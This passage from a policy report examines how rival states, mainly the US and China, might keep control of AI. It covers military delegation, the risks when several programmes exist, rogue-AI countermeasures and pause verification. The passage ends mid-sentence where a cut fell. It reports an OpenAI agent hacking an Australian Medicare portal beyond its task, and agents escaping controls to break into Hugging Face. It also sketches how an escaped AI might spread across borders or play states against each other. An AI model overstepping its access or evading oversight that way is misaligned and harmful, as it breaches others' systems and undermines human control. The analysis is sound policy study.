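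Proposals from 2026 lean towards protecting American AI. In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed making the AI industry more resilient in order to discourage conflict without disrupting American progress. Mueller was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called for a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The United States would commit itself to responses such as economic sanctions, keep its detailed plans largely secret, and issue a shorter, vaguer public warning.

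Better protection of American models would have mixed effects on control of AI. If China could not steal the models, the United States might keep its lead for longer and could use some of that lead to work on safety. But China would also know less about what American developers were building, and would have fewer ways to stop a reckless project without bombing it.

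## Handing decisions to AI under competitive pressure

States could gradually lose control by delegating too much to AI systems that follow their instructions, a danger that *Against racing to AGI* calls "gradual aligned AGI takeover". Competition with a rival pushes states to delegate decisions and can make it too damaging to take them back.

### How delegation spreads

An invented example from air defence shows how competitive pressure could lead a military command to hand decisions to AI. Two hostile states each require an officer to approve every shot at an incoming drone. Each approval takes 40 seconds, so four officers can approve 60 shots in ten minutes.

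1. One state lets software coordinate its attacks, and sends 240 drones in ten minutes. The defender would need 16 officers to keep up. With four, each officer has ten seconds per shot.
2. The defender tells its software to fire unless an officer objects, and most of the drones no longer get through.
3. The attacker adopts the same rule for its own defences. It also lets software choose targets, because its officers cannot find gaps quickly enough in a defence that reacts within seconds.
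4. Both states buy weapons and write plans that work only at this speed. They train fewer officers to make the decisions by hand, and the experienced ones retire.
5. A government that wants officers to approve each shot again would have to accept years of weakness while it retrained them, unless its rival did the same.

Each step in this example is a sensible response to the one before, and nobody sets out to give up control. At the end, the government can still switch the software off, but that ability is of little use if using it would mean losing the next war.

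The same thing could happen more slowly in an economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide. Countries could face similar pressure. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One requires people to approve every large loan and investment, and grows by 3% a year. The other leaves these decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After ten years the second economy is nearly twice the size of the first, and after 20 years it is 3.7 times the size. If both spend the same share of their income on defence, the first country's military spending falls behind at the same rate, and its government will find the approval rule hard to justify.

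Suppose the government drops the rule. People have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the country more dependent on AI. Taxes on AI companies' profits replace taxes on wages. A later government that restored the rule would lose growth and revenue, and would struggle to find enough people who could do the job.

Both examples assume that requiring human approval does a country more harm than good. If people caught enough expensive mistakes, the country that required approval might grow faster, and its rival would have a reason to copy it. The pressure to delegate is strongest where decisions are frequent and urgent, and where AI makes them at least as well as people do.

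### Accidents and permanent losses

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a military version of this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the American think tank CNAS. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but expected the pursuit to make loss of control more likely. Superior weapons may deter attacks, but they don't prevent accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to states that spend less on safety, and accidents in those states can harm everyone else.

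Danzig thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time. In a 2003 accident during the Iraq war, for example, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after their computer classified the plane as an enemy missile. The crew decided to fire, but they had little time and relied on the computer's mistaken classification.

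He also warned that once people depend on a technology, regaining control of it is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. His example was the insecurity of computer networks, which is much harder to fix now than it would have been when they were designed. He wanted the United States to plan for accidents and to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans.

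Danzig was mainly concerned with accidents and sabotage, from which a country might recover, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that would be effectively irreversible. They argue that governments have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that ran on AI would depend on its citizens even less. If machines replaced its police and soldiers, those people could no longer resist by refusing orders.

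One obvious remedy is for a government to tax AI profits and share the money among people who have lost their wages. This would leave those people better off, but it could make the problem worse, because they would then rely for income on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. They also describe pressures that don't come from foreign rivals. AI can be cheaper and faster than officials, and if a government can control it, it will not take bribes or build a power base of its own. Companies within a country also compete with each other. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore remove only one of several reasons to delegate to AI. A country that wanted to resist the other pressures might still need the agreement,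 because without it that country would fall behind its rival.

This argument rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence yet of how far the process would go. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, since a country with failing institutions might also struggle to build chips and power stations.

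Delegation could also make a sudden loss of control worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that poorly controlled AI weapons would make losing control more deadly. If software already ran much of an army, an AI system that escaped human control would have less to do before it could use force.

### Whether armed forces would give up command

Armed forces have their own reasons to resist handing decisions to AI. They train officers to command and hold them responsible for what their units do, and no commander wants a weapon that might fire on its own side. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, and notes that organisations' choices about a new technology generally shape its effects. An army could use AI throughout its operations and still require officers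 to make the decisions.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", is a good test of this objection, because the pressure to delegate was intense. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they ordered retaliation. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), they considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. The system that they brought into service in 1985 divided the work between people and machines:

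| Step | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Activate the system in a crisis | Senior leaders |
| Detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | Sensors |
| Establish that contact with the leadership was lost | Communications equipment |
| Decide to launch | Duty officers in a deep bunker |
| Pass the order to the surviving missiles | Rockets that broadcast it in flight |

The leaders delegated much of the work of confirming an attack, and they let fairly junior officers, but not a machine, order the launch. A false alarm could have started a nuclear war, and false alarms did happen. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

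Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to act quickly. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that leaders who were sure their own side would retaliate after an attack could wait when a warning was uncertain.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The system automated nearly everything except the last step, which was left to officers, and in that respect it supports the objection. It is less clear how much of a safeguard the officers were, since they had orders to launch when certain conditions held and might not have used much judgment. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that automatic launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and such states might not leave the last step to people as the Soviet Union did.

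The decision to launch nuclear weapons is also unusually easy to keep under human control. It is rare, a mistake would be catastrophic, and a state whose weapons can survive an attack gains little by deciding a few seconds sooner. Most military decisions are more like those in the air defence example, and armed forces have been more willing to delegate them. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot.

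In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A pilot usually still chooses the target, and software flies the last stretch. An army that insisted on manual control for that stretch too would hit its targets a fifth as often, based on the midpoints of those ranges.

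People can also keep making the decisions but have too little time to think about them. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

These cases suggest that armed forces keep large decisions but hand small ones to AI when speed or numbers make human control difficult. No government has handed the conduct of a war to AI. The change may not be permanent, since Ukrainian pilots could go back to flying their drones manually if the jamming stopped.

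Leaders could come to depend on AI's advice while keeping formal command. Rendall and colleagues expect this danger to be greatest in a crisis, when leaders have a lot of AI-generated data and little time. AI might reason more calmly than frightened people, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI programmed to treat each side as a rational actor might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

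### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI, but named no limits. The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each state remains free to use AI in all other weapons and in the early-warning systems a president relies on to judge whether an attack is under way.

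Donald Trump and Xi discussed a broader principle, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American account, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in a television interview the next day. His descriptions of the agreement varied. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

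Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so it does not limit the agreement to AI far beyond human ability. Trump and Xi had agreed on the term in September, according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention an agreement about military decisions.

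Even on Bessent's account, the Shenzhen agreement sets a lower standard than the Lima statement, because it requires a person's involvement rather than human control. An officer with ten seconds to approve each shot is involved but has little control. And if the agreement covers only major operations, a president could order a war and leave thousands of smaller decisions to software. Since delegation tends to begin with small decisions, the agreement would then do little to stop it from spreading.

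Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is complying with the Shenzhen agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how the agreement will work. Verification would be difficult even if both wanted it. Satellites cannot show whether a weapon's software requires an officer's approval. Inspectors could read the code or watch an exercise, but a state could change the software after they left. Records of every approval would not show whether the officers had time to think about each decision.

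The promise about nuclear weapons needs less checking because each government has its own reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war by mistake. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen agreement, but in a conventional battle decided by speed, a state could gain an advantage by secretly removing its officers from the decision. Its rival might not find out until the fighting had begun.

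## When one state's failure harms the others

A state could resist all the pressures described so far and still be harmed by an AI system that escaped in another country. Testing its own models for years would not stop a foreign one from breaking into its hospitals or power stations. According to the weakest-link argument, if one escaped system can harm everyone, people have to keep control in every state able to build such a system. This applies to allies as well as rivals, since an ally's mistake could do as much damage as an enemy's.

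### The arithmetic of several programmes

Suppose each AI programme has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and that a failure in one makes failure in the others no more likely. The chance that at least one of *n* programmes fails is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which comes to 9.75% for two programmes and 22.6% for five.

The more programmes there are, the less a careful state can reduce the total risk by itself. Making its own programme perfectly safe cuts the total from 9.75% to 5% when there is one other programme, but only from 22.6% to 18.5% when there are four others. If all five halved their risk instead, the total would fall to 11.9%. Even a state that cares only about itself therefore has a reason to want its rivals' AI to be safe.

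Failures would probably be correlated, because developers train their models in similar ways and some copy each other's models. If the only thing that could go wrong were a flaw shared by every programme, the risk would stay at 5% however many programmes there were. The middle column below shows the risk if there is a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats every programme, and separate flaws make up the rest of each programme's 5%.

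| Programmes | Separate flaws only | Some of each | One shared flaw only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 7.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 16.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 5% |

Shared flaws make it less likely that anything goes wrong than separate flaws would, but they make the damage worse if something does. If every state's best AI fails in the same way, no state has a trustworthy system left to help with the response. One failure can also cause another, for example if an escaped system breaks into a second laboratory and disables its safeguards. This adds to the damage without making the first failure any less likely.

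All these figures assume that a single escape is enough to harm everyone, which is much less plausible for today's systems than for a superintelligence.

### The unilateralist's curse

A programme can also endanger everyone if the people running it misjudge, in good faith, whether to go ahead. When any one member of a group can take a step that affects them all, the member who most overestimates the step's benefits is most likely to take it, even if everyone means well. Such steps therefore happen more often than they should. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

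Suppose five governments are each deciding whether to let AI systems do AI research without supervision. Doing so would be a disaster, and each government has a 90% chance of realising this. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%. If they had agreed to be bound by a majority vote, the chance would be under 1%.

A vote helps less if all five states rely on the same misleading safety test, because they will tend to make the same mistake. A vote can also stop a state from doing something useful that the others wrongly fear. And states have no majority rule for such decisions, so they would have to negotiate one first.

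### How the number of programmes could grow

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two states at or near the frontier of AI today, but it would cover less of the danger as other states, companies and criminal groups acquired dangerous systems.

One way to acquire a system is to steal it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but a thief could run it on a small cluster. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the largest open models, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Thieves would not get the staff who monitor the model or know its faults, so they could be more likely than the original developer to lose control of it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman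 and colleagues (2025) call on governments to strengthen the protection of model weights.

When developers publish their models' weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions about a fictional state-backed model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second half, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards. The players lost the leverage they had in the first half, when restraining a single developer could still help. Real open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

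Reductions in the computation needed for training add programmes more slowly, but are harder to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold, which would shorten that to a little over a year. An agreement limited to the United States and China might therefore hold for several years, or might fail soon after it is negotiated.

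Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks governments could reverse some of these changes, such as a refusal to accept inspections, and might with difficulty collect chips that had spread to many owners. But advances in training methods or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Even an unreleased model is a lasting problem, because its owner cannot prove to a rival that no copies remain. A deal made before anyone trains a dangerous model would therefore be much easier to enforce than one made afterwards. But talk of a deal could lead states that expect a ban to stockpile chips beforehand.

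A wider agreement could start without every state, since the two powers and the countries that supply their chips could limit what others build. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply, unless those states already had many untracked chips.

### Whether one safe AI could protect everyone

The weakest link would matter less if the leading state's AI were well aligned and could stop systems that escaped elsewhere. In the example with five programmes, suppose the leader still has a 5% chance of failure, but its AI stops nine out of ten escapes from the other four. The total risk falls from 22.6% to 6.9%. If the AI stops only half of the escapes, the total risk is 14.1%.

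This hope has some support in what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on LessWrong, explains the idea that if researchers solve alignment, aligned systems can fight for control as hard as misaligned ones. A lone escaped system would then face many opponents with far more computers. But the post also suggests that people could lose such a fight if they insisted on AI that only carried out simple, predictable orders. To win, they might have to give up some of the control they were fighting to keep by letting AI run the war at speeds no person could follow.

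The hope also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. An attacker needs only one working pathogen, while defenders have to protect whole populations. Defence looks more promising in computing, where AI can find flaws and software companies can send fixes to millions of machines, although many owners are slow to install them.

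*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a proposal to protect infrastructure well enough to withstand a hostile superintelligence. This would be difficult to achieve, but it would defend against rogue states and against a company that used obedient AI to seize power, as well as against escaped systems. The essay argues that even open-weight AI would then no longer threaten humanity's survival.

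Even a capable defender would face a diplomatic problem. An American AI would have to enter Chinese data centres to remove an escaped system from them, and China could hardly tell that operation from an American cyberattack. The United States would therefore need either China's permission, which requires some cooperation, or enough power to act without it, which is the dominance that rivals fear most.

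### An escape that crosses borders

Powerful AI runs across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is "no single plug to pull". An escaped system could rent or hijack machines in several countries. Each government could switch off only the machines on its own territory, and a copy that survived in one country could spread back to the others.

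A government under attack might also blame the wrong party. If an escaped system attacked China's power grid from computers in Virginia, the attack would look American. The system might encourage that mistake. It could also offer one state help against another, such as a rival's military secrets in return for a protected data centre. A government that expected its rival to accept such an offer would have a reason to accept first. No AI system is known to have tried this.

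*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Planning a response makes sense only for the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing now in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack, because nobody could organise a recovery afterwards.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

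To test how American officials might respond, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players, made up of 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts. Each group spent two hours acting as the senior committee that advises the president on national security.

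In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents were still spreading and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

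What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspect | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

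The exercise shows how much could depend on identifying the attacker, but it can't show whether cooperation would work. Nobody played China, and a Chinese government might suspect that the Americans were inventing a rogue AI to excuse an attack of their own. After a week, RAND also told the players who was responsible. A real government might have to decide how to respond while it still thought China was the most likely culprit.

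### What one state could do alone

A government that could not get a rival's help might try to stop an escaped system by itself. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures for RAND that the United States might be able to take at short notice and that could have worldwide effects:

| Measure | How it would work | Why it might fail |
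|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the ground damage electronics | Buildings shield computers, and covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions |
| Internet shutdown | Governments disable the systems that direct traffic, or disconnect cables and exchanges | Much of the equipment is abroad, and a capable AI might find other routes |
| Counter-AI software | Programs spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue AI or use up its computing power | Nobody has built them, and they might escape control themselves |

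The pulse is the most dangerous of the three. Vermeer warns that without prior communication it would look exactly like a nuclear first strike, and other nuclear powers might retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would also cripple power grids and computers that people would need to fight the AI. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since several states have nuclear weapons and any one of them could decide to set off a pulse.

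Shutting down the internet's address book would involve organisations in only a few countries, but it might not cut off an AI. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the central servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could also use numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would seriously harm everyone who depends on the internet. It would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

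Vermeer thinks counter-AI software is more promising, though highly speculative. The rogue AI would have to find computing power on machines it had broken into, while a government could give its own software whole data centres. But the restrictions needed to keep the government's software under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that planning with other countries before a crisis could produce better ones. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. These would do much less damage, but they would work only if every state where the system was running acted in time.

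### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government computer system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It failed to get restricted data from one Australian agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on June 19, Australian time, it hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

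OpenAI recorded the breach internally by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The longest delay was the nearly eight weeks between the breach and August 12, when OpenAI noticed it. The company took about four more weeks to tell Australia, and another nine days then passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it began that review after a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a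 company that hosts AI models. A duty to report breaches at once would have saved Australia at most about four weeks, because a developer cannot report what it hasn't noticed. In RAND's exercise, by contrast, officials knew within a week that AI agents were responsible.

Australia and the United States are close allies, so Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, and OpenAI had a business reason to stay on good terms with Australia. Even so, Australia heard about the breach from OpenAI and not from the US government. The same blog relays a report in the *Guardian* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met the acting prime minister earlier in September without mentioning the breach. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

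Notice would probably be harder to get from a rival. A Chinese laboratory that reported such a breach to Washington would reveal what its unreleased models could do, and might expect to be accused of spying. If American investigators found the intrusion first, they might well conclude that it was spying. But the Australian case was minor, and a developer would presumably report a breach faster if its agent had shut down a power grid.

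The breach falls far short of loss of control. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or established lasting access. The harm was small, and nobody had to make extreme sacrifices to contain it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and this case belongs near the bottom of such a scale. The Hugging Face incident is somewhat more worrying because several agents worked together, but it did not put them beyond human control either.

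The Medicare case supports part of the weakest-link argument. Australia does not build frontier AI and had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, yet it suffered a security breach because of an American company's failure. The case provides no evidence for the other part of the argument, that a single failure could be disastrous for everyone. It also suggests that a developer can lose track of an agent for weeks without losing the ability to shut it down. A more capable system could spread in that time.

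Australia has since decided to make companies report AI breaches and to create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A national law can influence a company like OpenAI, which wants Australian customers. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to apologise to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Such a law would have little influence over a foreign military laboratory. Australia would depend on other governments to tell it about breaches by such laboratories, and the safety channel that the United States and China agreed on in September includes only those two countries.

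## Shared safety research and a verified pause

A channel for warnings helps only after something has gone wrong. Rival states could also cooperate earlier, by sharing research that makes AI safer or by agreeing to pause development and letting each other check that the pause is kept. Sharing research takes less trust, because each state goes on building AI and need only worry about what it gives away. In a pause, each state also gives up progress, and it could fall badly behind if its rival carried on in secret.

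### Research that rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four fields of safety research by whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Field | What rivals might do together | Main dangers |
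|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn a data centre's weaknesses, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agree on standards for reporting incidents or protecting model weights | A state bends the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Share computers and software for safety experiments | A rival uses them to build more capable AI |
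| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | The tests reveal military secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to share, though they don't call either risk-free or advise against the other two fields. Proving how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to get a model's best possible performance, and their methods can make it more useful. Asking a model to think step by step, for instance, helps testers find its limits and also makes it better at many tasks. Rivals could avoid some of these problems by choosing less sensitive subjects, such as how often models make false statements. They could also guard against backdoors by publishing the code and paying people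 who find flaws in it.

Alignment is not one of the four fields, although a way to keep superintelligence under control might be the most valuable thing a state could share. It might also be one of the hardest to share, because methods that make AI safer can make it more capable too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made the models both safer and more capable.

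Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

Joint work on verification also has a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. In 1974, their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had never agreed on how to check compliance. They agreed on new rules after the experiment, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

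### The American nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union, its enemy. These locks open only with a code, and the United States had begun to fit them to nuclear weapons it kept in Europe. Bucknall and colleagues think it could share the designs because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

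Alignment research may not meet the second condition. An alignment method might fit in a short paper, but it might also depend on training data, software and years of experience with one company's models, all of which would help a rival build better AI. An AI system that reliably follows orders is also a better weapon, whereas the locks did not make a bomb more destructive.

The Soviet Union also had little to lose by using locks. It had its own reasons to stop officers from launching without permission, so the United States did not have to check what the Soviets did with the designs. By contrast, a state in an AI race might receive an excellent safety method and not use it because applying it would take three months.

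A later attempt to help another nuclear power was less successful. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but had not shared the locks. American officials saw legal obstacles, and the Pakistanis suspected that American technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. China could have the same suspicion about an American model designed to monitor other models. Publishing the model would not remove that suspicion, because nobody can yet reliably inspect a trained model for hidden behaviour.

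Shared safety research is most useful to a state that wants to be careful but does not know how, and much less useful to one that knows how but is in too much of a hurry.

### What a pause would check

Plan A, the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, would give both states more time. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would make their deal in 2029, continue developing AI slowly until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and then pause until 2040.

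The checks would start with chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would tell these factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would make sure they did. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors could trace many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

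The other 1.5% could still be the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, at least 30 times as many as developers need to train a frontier model today. That figure is based on the project's scenario, which has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. The project expects a secret programme to have only about 500,000, and to fall far behind open programmes with some 200 times as many chips for research. This is less reassuring during a full pause, because the open programmes would stop advancing and be easier to overtake.

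A state would struggle to evade the checks by training on ordinary devices. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from the same blog, cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest training run so far on chips in scattered locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

Barnett's plan in *The Closing Window* has similar checks but a stricter aim. States would ban any training run above a set amount of computation and move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres. New chips could report their location and stop working if anyone disabled the reporting. Monitoring equipment inside the data centres would distinguish training from ordinary use of existing models, which would remain legal. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could confirm that nobody had altered the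 chips.

A developer might try to split one large training run among many small groups of chips that nobody monitors. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory such groups may have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them.

Governments would also have to restrict research, because better methods would let developers do more with the computation they were still allowed. Inspectors can't count ideas, but they could regularly interview researchers about their work. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI research, so rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. Neither method would work well once AI systems could do the research. Plan A relies on making research transparent, so that each side can see what the other is learning.

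Some of this equipment does not exist in a form that states could trust. Barnett says monitoring mechanisms have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Yet Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty is the basis of Barnett's plan, think their agreement would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect today. Both can be true because states could use a cruder method: switching off their AI chips and letting foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be easy to check, but states would lose everything that existing AI does for their economies.

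### When openness is dangerous

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on Plan A, describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. States have rarely managed to make such deals, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would also endanger the inspected state, the two will keep arming even though both would gain from a deal.

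One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed wide access to find hidden weapons programmes. American intelligence used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the sites those forces used. Iraq therefore had good reason to fear inspections whether or not it was hiding weapons.

AI inspections would create similar dangers. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and some strategists already propose attacking a rival's data centres to stop its AI projects. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors counting chips could learn how a site is protected. Some chips are probably in military data centres, which neither government would want to open to inspectors.

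Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement limited to superintelligence could avoid much of this. They use another of Vaynman's ideas, developed with Tristan Volpe, that a technology is easier to control when inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not integrated into the wider economy or the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. But a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody yet depends on superintelligence for anything. States could also keep the chips they use for large training runs separate from those that run military AI.

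That argument is stronger for the finished technology than for the work that leads to it. Developers use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers. Inspectors would have to go inside the facilities to tell which they were doing, and that is where the problem Coe and Vaynman describe is worst.

Careful design can limit how much verification reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with cameras limited to an agreed resolution. Under the first START treaty of 1991, American and Soviet inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. A device that reported only the total computation used in a data centre would similarly limit what AI inspectors learned, if both sides trusted the device.

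### Why time runs out on a pause

Even a pause that both states want could become too expensive to verify. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes.

Suppose instead that both agree to pause for 36 months. Gan values this at 2.5 for each state, and a race at 1.0. A state that secretly advances while its rival does nothing gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both would cheat. If inspectors catch one of them in time, the other restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating does not pay if

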